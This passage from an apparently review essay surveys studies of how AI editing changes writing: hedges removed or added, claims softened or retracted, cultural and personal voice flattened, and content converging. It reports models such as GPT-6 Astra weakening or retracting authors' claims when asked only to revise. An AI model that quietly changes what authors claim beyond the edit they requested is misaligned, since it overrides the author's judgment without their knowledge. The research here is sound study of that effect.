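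The tilt toward greater certainty is weaker in paraphrasing, the task that most resembles polishing. Averaged over the five models, 26.7% of the paraphrased scientific findings became more certain and about 24% became less certain, so drift in both directions is a bigger problem there than overconfidence. The tilt is stronger when models rewrite findings as news, perhaps because they imitate the confident style of science journalism. Journalists' own versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, though the journalists had different information and aims.

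Several rounds of AI editing could distort an author's claims more than one round. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. These figures apply to text that no person checked between rounds.

Better instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty, distortion in the scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1% and the tilt towards certainty disappeared. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), instructions to preserve a writer's voice also worked only partly. Summaries are riskier than paraphrases because a model has to leave things out. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that three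 of the ten models it tested drew broader conclusions than the original texts in 26% to 73% of their summaries, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

### Hedging in published abstracts

If models often remove hedges, published papers should contain fewer of them. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) counted ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences. The rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words in papers that predate ChatGPT to 1.45 in later ones. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000. Since the average abstract has 177 words, the fall amounts to one fewer hedge in every 13 abstracts.

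The comparison divides papers by date, not by whether their authors used a model. Two of the four conferences appear only in the later period. Hedging also fell within each of the other two, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so the change in the mix of conferences can't fully explain the decline. But the field's topics also changed, and the analysis doesn't adjust for that. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common. This isn't convincing, because authors under pressure to sound confident could cut "may" without adding "demonstrate".

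A rough calculation also suggests that models aren't the only cause. If they reword a share *s* of the text and remove a fraction *r* of the hedges from it, overall hedging falls by *s* × *r*. With Liang and colleagues' estimate of 22.5% for computer science abstracts as *s*,

*r* = 0.228 / 0.225 ≈ 1.01

Even if models had removed every hedge from the sentences they reworded, that would not quite explain the whole fall in hedging. If they had reworded 40% of sentences, they would still have had to remove 57% of the hedges in them. Model editing could explain the whole fall if it was much more common at these conferences than estimated, or if light edits that the estimate misses also removed hedges. Otherwise, authors must also have hedged less in their own sentences, possibly because they had picked up the style from models.

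### Polishing and revising for reviewers

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, and varied the wording of the request. Another model then counted ungrounded qualifications, meaning sentences that limit or question a claim without any support in the original paragraph, and recorded whether each original claim had survived.

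When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the 12 models added ungrounded qualifications. Their versions contained 0.02 to 0.06 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. When asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra produced versions with 0.94 per 100 words.

GPT-6 Astra also weakened the authors' claims under some requests. In the table, a claim is softened if the model made it more tentative or limited it to the settings the authors tested. A claim is retracted if the new version describes it as unproven, untrue or true only in a narrower form.

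| Request to GPT-6 Astra | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

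In a paper with 50 claims, a request to polish would lead to 0.1 retractions on average, compared with almost five for a request to address reviewers' likely concerns. The other models seldom retracted so many claims. When asked to address reviewers' concerns, Claude Opus 5.5 softened 15% of claims and retracted 1.1%. But three recent GPT models retracted between 11% and 25% of claims when they first wrote a critical review of the paragraph. Two of these three rarely retracted anything when they revised a paragraph just once.

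One of the original papers presents ACML, a method for communication between AI agents. GPT-6 Astra changed a sentence about it when asked to make the paragraph hold up under review:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Before | "The results imply that ACML is a general model" |
| After | "Although these findings do not establish general applicability, they motivate further evaluation of ACML" |

The experimental results are the same in both versions, but a reader could cite the first as evidence that the method works generally, and would conclude from the second that nobody knows yet whether it does.

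To check whether such retractions were justified, two PhD students read the full papers and assessed 58 claims from the rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns. The automatic check had marked 46 of these as retracted, but the students agreed on only 18, so the true retraction rate may be nearer 4% than 9.5%. Both students considered 13 of the 18 retractions warranted and only one unnecessary. None of the 18 was a claim that both thought the paper supported. GPT-6 Astra mostly withdrew explanations the authors had never tested and claims that went beyond the results.

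GPT-6 Astra also made mistakes. One paper used readability scores to confirm that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify research more than the other summaries it studied. The model replaced this finding with the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

The added qualifications were less useful than the retractions. The students checked 60 of them, from GPT-6 Astra and two other models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Four other PhD students, who didn't know where the texts came from, rated the authors' apparent certainty at 4.35 out of 5 in GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs and 3.38 in its reviewer-oriented ones. But AI reviewers scored the reviewer-oriented versions more than a point higher on a ten-point scale, which gives authors a reason to accept them.

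### Why the experiments disagree

Belem and colleagues found that about half of paraphrased scientific findings changed in certainty, whereas Liao and colleagues found that polishing left claims almost untouched. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Liao and colleagues counted ungrounded qualifications, which can only detect added caution, so a model that changed "may improve accuracy" to "improves accuracy" would get a perfect score. They had a category for strengthened claims, but their main results concern softened and retracted ones. Polishing could therefore remove hedges without contradicting their finding that it adds no unsupported caution. The judge used by Belem and colleagues also counted slight differences in tone, many of which would probably be classed as unchanged if whole claims were compared.

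Whether a sentence comes out stronger or weaker could also depend on which company's model the author uses. The five models in the main certainty experiment are mostly small, but Belem and colleagues also tested larger ones on news rewriting. GPT-5.4 nano made 23.2% of the findings more certain and about 21% less certain, while the full-size GPT-5.4 made 15.1% more certain and about 31% less certain. In the experiment on defensive writing, unsupported caution increased from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and was highest in GPT-6 Astra. Both results suggest that the more capable GPT models lean towards caution. Claude Opus 4.7 instead increased certainty more often than it reduced it, making 31.7% of the findings more certain and 24% less certain.

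How much the text changes probably depends most on the wording of the request. "Revise for grammar" and "rewrite at a similar length" produced very different amounts of change in the students' essays, as did "polish" and "address reviewers' concerns" in the research papers. Yet studies of chat logs would count all four as requests to edit the user's text. None of the three experiments tested translation, where authors may be least able to notice a change.

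### When an edit becomes a change of judgment

Suppose the councillor writes that closing the library "may save £40,000 a year". If a model replaces "a year" with "annually", her claim stays the same. If it replaces "may" with "will", she has stated as certain something she only thought possible. If it adds that the council hasn't yet counted the cost of redundancy payments, her letter contains what might be a reasonable doubt, but one she never raised.

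A useful test of whether an edit changes a claim is whether the new sentence needs different evidence from the old one. A writer who changes "may" to "will", for example, needs a budget that somebody has checked instead of a plausible estimate. By this test, changing one word can change the claim, even if rewording the whole sentence would not.

If the councillor notices the "will", checks the budget and keeps the word, she has still made the judgment herself. If she sends the letter without noticing the word, the model's edit has determined how firmly she commits herself, though she only asked it to improve her English.

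This holds whether or not the model was right. The warranted retractions improved the papers, but GPT-6 Astra was given only one paragraph of each, so it couldn't check the claims against the other sections. An author who accepted every change would have ended up with both the warranted retractions and the mistake about *eLife*, and only someone who knew the whole paper could tell them apart.

Checking is also harder when a model changes more. If a light polish makes perhaps a dozen changes, an author who compares the two versions will probably notice a missing "may". The author is more likely to miss it among the several hundred changes in a full rewrite.

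## Does polishing change cultural and personal voice?

An edit can change how a writer comes across without changing the claims. Suppose the councillor writes to a resident, "Closing the library is daft. You know what the Tuesday bus is like." A model might change this to "Closing the library would be ill-advised, given the limitations of local public transport." Both versions need about the same evidence, so her claim hasn't changed. But the edit removes her own word, "daft", and makes her less blunt. It also drops "you know", which she used to address the resident as a neighbour who has waited for that bus.

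A writer's voice is largely word choice, directness and what the writer assumes the reader already knows. Some of these habits are personal, and others are common to the writer's region, profession or culture. When a letter loses the councillor's voice, the resident learns less about who is writing and how she sees him, though he isn't misled about the library. The loss is also harder for her to check than a claim, because she can compare a figure with the budget but has only her own sense of whether the letter sounds like her.

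### Suggestions while typing

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested whether a model shifts cultural voice in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, wrote unaided, while the others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

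In the average task, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. Across all 12,015 suggestions, the rate was only 12.3%, because people who accepted fewer suggestions were shown more of them. Even so, the model supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts and 42% in the Americans', which is much more than polishing.

The two groups' writing converged. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic, measured with embeddings, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A classifier that predicted the writer's country was right for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the leave email, which gave writers no reason to mention a national dish, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55%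 of the assisted emails.

Corrected grammar can't explain all of this, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model pulled Indian writing towards Western styles. Indian texts moved further towards unaided American writing than American texts did towards unaided Indian writing, but the Indian texts also contained more of the model's wording, which could account for some of the difference.

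The examples illustrate the cultural shift. Writing unaided about Diwali, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, mentioned "traditional Indian breakfast items" and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An Indian family has little reason to call its breakfast Indian, so the phrase reads like an explanation for foreigners. On biryani, an unaided writer specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg, raita and a date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices".

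These are selected pairs of essays by different people, and the assisted Diwali essay does mention oil lamps and fireworks. Still, they suggest that writers accept phrases like "joyous celebrations" because they are true of Diwali and leave nothing to correct. A wrong name is easier to spot. When Indian participants began writing about a public figure, the model almost always suggested a Westerner first, and none of them wrote about the first person it suggested.

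### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, September 2026) tested whole drafts instead of short suggestions. The 86 Japanese and 89 American participants, all full-time employees, wrote in their native languages, so weak English was not a factor.

The study uses the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context communication, which relies on shared background for much of its meaning, and low-context communication, which puts that meaning into words. High-context writers tend to be indirect and to soften anything that might burden the reader. Sakai and colleagues counted how often signs of this style, such as apologies and "would it be possible to", appeared per 100 words.

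Each participant wrote three emails to a supervisor, one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could request a draft, one direct and one indirect, and edit it freely. The unaided Japanese emails contained more indirect and softening phrases than the American ones. The table shows how the count changed when people used a draft.

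| Participants | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

An increase of 4.90 per 100 words adds about seven apologies, polite requests and similar phrases to a 150-word email. One American writing unaided told the boss, "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another, who had the indirect draft, apologized "for the inconvenience during your busy schedule" and asked whether it would be possible to reconsider.

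Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture, but this follows almost automatically from how little people edited. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so each email ended up close to the draft's style. The shift in a writer's style is therefore roughly the distance between the draft's style and their own, which is small when the two already match. The more informative result is that people left most of the mismatch in place. Japanese participants edited the direct drafts slightly more than the indirect ones, and Americans edited both kinds about equally.

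Everyday shifts are probably smaller, because the researchers deliberately chose drafts that differed as much as possible. For the favour, a request for leave, the direct draft came from an English prompt and was translated for Japanese participants. Drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.48 indirect or softening phrases per 100 words, compared with 7.75 for English prompts, so a Japanese employee would usually start from a more suitable draft. The analysis also covers only people who requested both drafts, as 97% of the Japanese and 64% of the Americans did. One American who declined said that writing from real feelings "feels more genuine".

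### Making a draft sound like oneself

People may edit more when their own voice matters to them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues gave 81 people writing tasks such as wedding vows, eulogies and letters of apology (*Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, April 2026). Each person wrote two texts unaided. For the others, participants listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they revised it to match their personal style.

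To measure style, the researchers used embeddings from a network trained to place texts by the same author close together. They tested the network by giving it an unaided text, along with another text by each of the 81 participants, and having it identify the author. It ranked the right person first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The table gives the estimates for tasks in which participants rated personal style as most important.

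| Draft | Similarity to the writer's unaided texts | Similarity to model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| After editing | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Editing closed about two-fifths of the gap between the two columns. The drafts moved towards each writer's own style more than towards other people's, so participants did more than make the text sound generically human. But an edited draft still resembled other participants' edited drafts more than it resembled the writer's unaided texts.

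The participants rated the edited drafts as representing their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit a model's draft, 20 chose to write without AI, and 3 chose to use the draft unedited. The sample leans towards people who like to edit, because Baumler and colleagues excluded anyone who never changed a draft.

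One participant shortened "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others changed "assistance" to "help", switched to British spelling or added religious language to a eulogy. Edited drafts had five times as many contractions as the originals. But participants removed only 23% of the em dashes, a well-known sign of AI writing, and rarely changed less well-known signs, such as the model's overuse of "exploring" and "guiding".

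It isn't obvious whether to trust the measurement or the writers. The writers may have missed traces of the model that a close friend would notice, and nobody asked the people who might receive such letters. But the measure also counts habits that few writers would defend as part of their voice, so proofreading can lower the score. One participant added two lines containing a typo and two commas without spaces after them, and the draft's similarity to that person's unaided writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. With those errors corrected, the similarity was only 0.70.

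### Writing in a second language

For many people, unaided writing reflects their voice poorly. A researcher who is courteous and precise in Korean may sound abrupt in English because she doesn't know the phrases that would soften a criticism. Polishing could bring her English closer to how she means to sound. None of these three experiments tests this. The Japanese employees wrote in Japanese, Agarwal and colleagues expected their Indian participants to be fluent in English, and Baumler and colleagues admitted only fluent speakers, reasoning that others may have a less clear sense of their style in English.

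*Large language models reshape the language of science* cites earlier research that found scientists working in a second language often need more effort to read, write, present and revise their work. If a model saves them some of that effort, they may be glad to give up a few turns of phrase in exchange.

The same study suggests that polishing doesn't make everyone write alike. Its researchers had models polish abstracts from 2020, with instructions to keep the meaning. One set came from authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions, and the other from authors with English names at American or British ones. Polishing shifted both sets towards longer words and simpler sentence structure. But the differences between the two groups persisted and were far larger than the changes from polishing.

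This is only weak evidence that cultural voice survives. The researchers compared group averages, which can't show what happened to any one author's voice, and measures such as word length and clauses per sentence reveal little about directness or shared knowledge. The groups also write about different subjects. In the larger collections the abstracts came from, 59% of the American and British papers were in the social sciences, compared with 11% of the Chinese ones. Some of the differences that survived polishing may therefore be between fields, such as sociology and engineering, rather than between cultures.

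The evidence that polished language helps these authors publish more is weaker still. Among 477,865 authors, those in the Chinese group whose vocabulary became more complex in 2024 gained in output relative to comparable authors in the English-speaking group. The regression relates the change in an author's yearly output to the change in complexity. Its slope is −0.0015 papers per unit of complexity for English-speaking authors, with 0.0013 added for Chinese authors:

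−0.0015 + 0.0013 = −0.0002

Among Chinese authors, changes in vocabulary had almost no relation to changes in output. The relative gain arises because English-speaking authors whose vocabulary became more complex did slightly worse than other English-speaking authors, so the gain is hard to attribute to better English.

### How readers judge polished text

Readers' judgments are better evidence of a benefit. In May 2026, Miletić and Falk reported a pilot study in which 20 language technology researchers compared 200 pairs of passages. One passage in each pair came from a paper written before ChatGPT and held in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. The other was GPT-3.5's improved version of that passage.

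Readers compared the versions on a scale where 0 meant no preference and 2 a strong preference for the polished version. The average was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity, meaning how genuine the author seemed and how connected to the author the reader felt. Trustworthiness did not differ significantly. Polishing helped on average but not reliably, since readers often preferred the original. Five raters interviewed afterwards had generally negative opinions of AI writing, even though the ratings as a whole favoured it.

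The result for authenticity is only weak evidence against the idea that polishing makes writers lose their voice, because the raters judged single passages, mostly from introductions. Without the author's other writing to compare, they could tell whether a passage sounded sincere but not whether it sounded like its author. A scientific introduction also has less personal voice than a wedding vow. For a paper that strangers will read for its results, clearer prose probably matters more than a recognizable style.

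### Choosing a voice and accepting one

A writer can have good reasons to give up some of her voice. If the Korean researcher asks for standard academic English so that reviewers will focus on her results, she has chosen the style and the model carries out her decision. The American who asked for a draft and sent the boss an apology probably made no such choice. The experiment set the email's topic, and the style came from the model's draft.

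The two tests of delegated judgment give different results for style. Participants in all three writing experiments could reject or rewrite anything, so they had the control we would expect if the AI were only editing. But the email study shows that the same person would have addressed a supervisor quite differently if given a different draft. The model influenced how participants expressed themselves even though they hadn't decided to delegate anything.

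Even if people use models only to edit their writing, the companies that train the models can gain influence over how people write to one another. That is much less than influence over what people decide, and some writers will welcome it. But changes in wording can sometimes affect decisions too. If a model turns a normally blunt employee's "we need to revert changes" into an apology and a request to reconsider, a supervisor may conclude that the objection isn't serious.

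## Does AI-assisted writing make content more alike?

If people use models only for editing, their texts should grow more alike in style, while their topics, arguments and conclusions stay as varied as before. If they let models supply the content, the content should grow more alike too, because many people would be getting it from the same few models.

AI-assisted writing does become more alike in style, but it is harder to measure whether the content does too. In Baumler and colleagues' experiment on personal writing, the model drafts that participants edited were still more alike in style than the texts they wrote alone. Abdulhai and colleagues compared revisions of the same student essays and found that the models' changes moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own changes moved them in varied directions.

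### Comparing claims instead of wording

Suppose four residents write to the council about the library, and someone lists the claims in each letter. A year later the residents write again, this time with arguments from an AI model.

| Resident | Claims in the unaided letter | Claims in the letter with a model's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A | Poor buses; benefit applications | Children's reading; benefit applications |
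| B | Running costs; old building | Children's reading; benefit applications |
| C | Children's reading; benefit applications | Children's reading; meeting place |
| D | Running costs; lack of parking | Benefit applications; meeting place |

Let the similarity of two letters be the number of claims they share, divided by the number of different claims in the two together. Four letters make six pairs. Among the unaided letters, A and C share one claim out of three, B and D do too, and the other four pairs share nothing. In the second set, A and B are identical and every other pair shares one claim out of three. The averages are:

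unaided: (2 × 1/3) / 6 ≈ 0.11

with the model's arguments: (1 + 5 × 1/3) / 6 ≈ 0.44

If the residents had asked the model only to polish their first letters, the wording might have become very similar, but the figure for claims would have stayed at 0.11.

A comparison group is necessary because content can converge for other reasons. Suppose four residents who never use a model also wrote at both times, and their average rose from 0.11 to 0.22 because the local paper ran a story about benefit applications. The model would then account for only 0.22 of the 0.33 rise in the first group.

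To separate a text's content from its wording, researchers can have a model extract the key points, or have it rewrite every text in one plain style, as Bao and colleagues did for their detector. Many studies skip this step and average the cosine similarity between embeddings of the full texts, which mixes content with everything else the embeddings encode.

Text length alone can make it seem that writing has become more alike. Liu and Shu (2026) showed this in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* by rechecking an earlier study by Liu, which had reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit, a discussion site, became more alike after ChatGPT's release. With the same type of embedding, keeping the first 150 words of a comment instead of the first 10 raised average similarity by eight times the reported effect. When Liu and Shu properly accounted for length,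 the effect disappeared. They could not confirm that any of 11 other studies that track similarity over time or compare periods had corrected for length.

### Writing with and without a model

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Readers rated stories by people who could request five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories. But access to ideas also made the stories more alike. When writers could request one idea, a story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the range of scores among unaided stories.

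Liu and Shu reanalysed these stories too. The assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer, but some of the effect seemed to remain after correcting for length, at borderline significance (p = 0.06). A common adjustment to embeddings, which subtracts the average vector and rescales what is left, made the assisted stories look more varied than the unaided ones. Liu and Shu trace this reversal to the rescaling, so the original finding probably stands. That finding concerns people who took plots from a model and wrote the sentences themselves, not people who used a model to polish their own writing.

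Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closer to separating content from wording. They hired 38 writers to write 300 short opinion essays. The writers worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Both models suggested ways to continue the text. Padmakumar and He then used another model to reduce each essay to about seven key points, and measured how much the word sequences in those points overlapped between essays on the same topic.

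| Condition | Share of text from the model | Average similarity of key points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0% | 0.154 |
| With GPT-3 | 36% | 0.158 |
| With InstructGPT | 32% | 0.166 |

Only the rise with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It came mainly from the passages the model supplied, while the writers' own passages were as varied as before. This is some of the clearest evidence that content converges where people take it from a model. But the effect is modest, at about 8%. Part of it could also reflect similar wording rather than similar content, because the key points were sentences from a summary.

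Later experiments suggest the effect depends on the task and on who leads. In a programming study, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), solutions to algorithmic problems were much more alike when people had help from a model, but solutions to open-ended design problems were as varied as unaided ones. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less diverse when the model led or made suggestions, in contrast to a mode based on questions.

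*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of getting varied product ideas from GPT-4o. Asking for a single idea in each of many separate sessions sharply reduced diversity. This resembles ordinary use, where thousands of people each ask once and the model can't avoid repeating ideas it gave to someone else. Human guidance in exploring the problem improved variety considerably, but people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas.

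### Different models, similar answers

People who use different companies' models could still write alike if the models give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. The average similarity between two models' answers, measured with embeddings, ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

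The percentages are less striking than they look, because two answers to the same request score as similar even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this using answers from the original project. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers address the same topic in a similar form. Some convergence remained beyond this, since pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

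Counting the ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. A model classified 90.2% of the original project's answers as comparing time to a river, which is a heavy concentration. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would make it in reply to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants but discarded it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

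They also found that with the two most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A writer who asks for something unusual can therefore avoid the standard answer, but may get one of the same few alternatives as other people who ask.

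### Code that looks alike and works differently

Computer programs allow a cleaner test than essays because it is easier to separate what a program does from how it is written. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where contestants compete to solve the same machine-learning problem.

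Many of these programs set a random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices so that others can reproduce the result. Programmers generally treat the number as arbitrary, though some had long used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026.

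Burtch then masked the seeds and compared the programs within each contest on two measures. One tracked the literal code, and the other used embeddings that place programs close together if they take the same approach. By mid-2026, the literal code had grown more alike by a total of roughly 9% of the average distance between programs. The approaches showed no significant convergence.

The non-significant result for approaches is weak evidence, because its margin of error includes a decline as fast as the one for literal code. Burtch also centred and rescaled the embeddings, the same adjustment that reversed the result for Doshi and Hauser's stories. A second measure, which counts the independent ways a contest's programs differ, avoids the rescaling and is more convincing. It fell steadily for literal code and did not fall for approaches.

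The convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing plots. It did not extend to the machine-learning algorithms contestants used. Burtch argues that contestants tell the model which algorithm they want but leave the names and routine steps to it, and that whatever they leave to it converges on common defaults. On this account, convergence marks the choices people have delegated, which is what the test requires. But Kaggle rewards contestants who find something their rivals have missed, and Burtch expects more convergence of approach in routine work, where nobody gains by being different.

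The evidence for prose is thinner. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that the style became more uniform while the core content remained the same. Burtch also cites a randomized trial in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without reducing the range of their ideas. Both results fit the view that people use AI only for editing, though a model could preserve the content of an existing text and still change what people write when they start with the model.

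### Topics and citations in science

The most cited evidence that AI narrows science comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They measured the range of topics by how widely samples of papers spread out in an embedding space. The range was 4.63% narrower for papers that used AI than for the others. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not.

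This is convergence of content, but it is weak evidence about writing. Hao and colleagues identified AI use from titles and abstracts, and most of what they found was older machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images. A biologist who had ChatGPT write a whole paper on frogs would probably count as not using AI. The narrowing most likely occurred because machine-learning methods need data, so researchers who use them gather around problems with plenty of it. That cause is unrelated to delegated judgment, since the researchers may have chosen those problems quite deliberately.

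Other work finds more novelty in research that uses AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more unusual combinations of existing knowledge and more new objects of study. Both findings could be true, since each paper may be original in some way while the papers as a group concentrate in fewer areas. The study excludes AI help with writing because publication records don't show it systematically.

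Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 in an article in *Science*. They searched abstracts for words typical of language models, then compared authors' output before and after their first paper with such words to that of similar authors who had no such papers. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from easier writing in English. The size of the gains is less certain, because an author who is about to publish more papers has more chances to be detected as an adopter.

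The study's citation result is evidence against convergence. After adopting a model, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months younger and slightly less cited. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, readers who reached arXiv through Bing also opened books 26% more often, relative to those who came through Google.

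So models don't seem to be steering everyone towards the same famous papers. But these figures describe the average reference and don't measure how much different authors' references overlap. If a model recommended the same obscure book to a thousand authors, each would appear to read more widely, even though their reference lists had become more alike. An author who cites a book because a model suggested it has also let the model choose some of the content, unless the author read the book and judged it relevant.

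Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished prose has lost its value as a sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers that showed them. They conclude that complex language from a model often disguises weak research. Authors with weak results may rely on models more heavily, but either way an editor can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign that the author has thought hard about the subject.

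### Where the test can fail

Content can converge without anyone delegating judgment, as it did when the local paper ran its story about benefit applications. Liu and Shu found the same pattern in Reddit comments at the time of 30 political events. Comments in separate discussions became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. Research topics also go in and out of fashion, over longer periods. Thousands of computer scientists began to study language models after ChatGPT's release, so a simple comparison of papers before and after 2022 would show topics converging even if everyone had written unaided.

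Selection can have the same effect if the people who adopt models are newcomers drawn to popular subjects. Burtch checked for this by following contestants who had competed before ChatGPT existed. The text of their code also became more alike, but their approaches again did not, so newcomers can't fully explain the change in code. Few studies of papers have checked for this.

The test can also miss delegation while it is still uncommon. Two texts converge on a model's content only if both authors took their content from it. If a fifth of the residents did so, both letters would contain the model's arguments in only about 4% of pairs (0.2 × 0.2). With the figures from the example, and if a model's letter is no more like an unaided one than two unaided letters are like each other, average similarity would rise by

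0.04 × (0.44 − 0.11) ≈ 0.013

That is a rise from 0.11 to about 0.12, which could be easy to overlook in a study. If half the residents delegated, the average would reach 0.19.

Even widespread delegation doesn't necessarily make content more alike. The writers who used GPT-3 took about a third of their text and roughly 40% of their key points from it, yet their essays were not significantly more similar to each other than essays written without AI. GPT-3's suggestions were more varied than InstructGPT's.

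Editing instructions can have a similar effect. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays under three prompts and had GPT-5 score the results. With the prompt "Please improve the following essay", the variance in scores for how well the parts of an essay connected fell by 78%, but the variance in scores for the range of viewpoints rose by 30%. The largest rise in that variance, 46%, came with the prompt that delegated the most, which told the model to rewrite the essay "in your own way". Two essays with different scores might still discuss some of the same viewpoints, but these results are not evidence that more delegation means less variety.

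Letters also differ because people put different details in their prompts. A resident who mentions her wheelchair will get a different letter from one who mentions his night shifts, even if both let the model decide whether to oppose the closure. Because a model picks its words partly at random, two residents who type the same question may get opposite recommendations. If both send the answer unread, the council receives one letter for the closure and one against, though neither resident decided which side to take.

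## Can authors show how they wrote a text and defend it?

The council couldn't tell from those two letters that neither resident had decided anything. It would have to find out how the residents wrote the letters, or ask them to defend their claims. Mistakes that an attentive reader would have caught, such as a reference to a report that doesn't exist, also give some idea of how closely a writer checked the text.

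### Records of the writing process

Suppose the councillor's word processor keeps every version of her letter about the library, and her chatbot keeps their conversation. In her notes from Monday, she argues that the buses are too infrequent for residents to use the library in the next town. She first asked the model for help on Wednesday, so that argument can't have come from the conversation. The chat log also shows that the model offered five more arguments and she used two. She could evidently reject its suggestions, which is much of what the control test requires.

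Some editing programs automatically record how a writer produced a text. The one in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) logs each request for a suggestion, the text the model offered, and whether the writer accepted or ignored it. But if the councillor dropped an argument, a log wouldn't show whether she thought it false or merely too long. A log also doesn't always show whether the writer already held a view that the model had just listed, as in one transcript from the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues.

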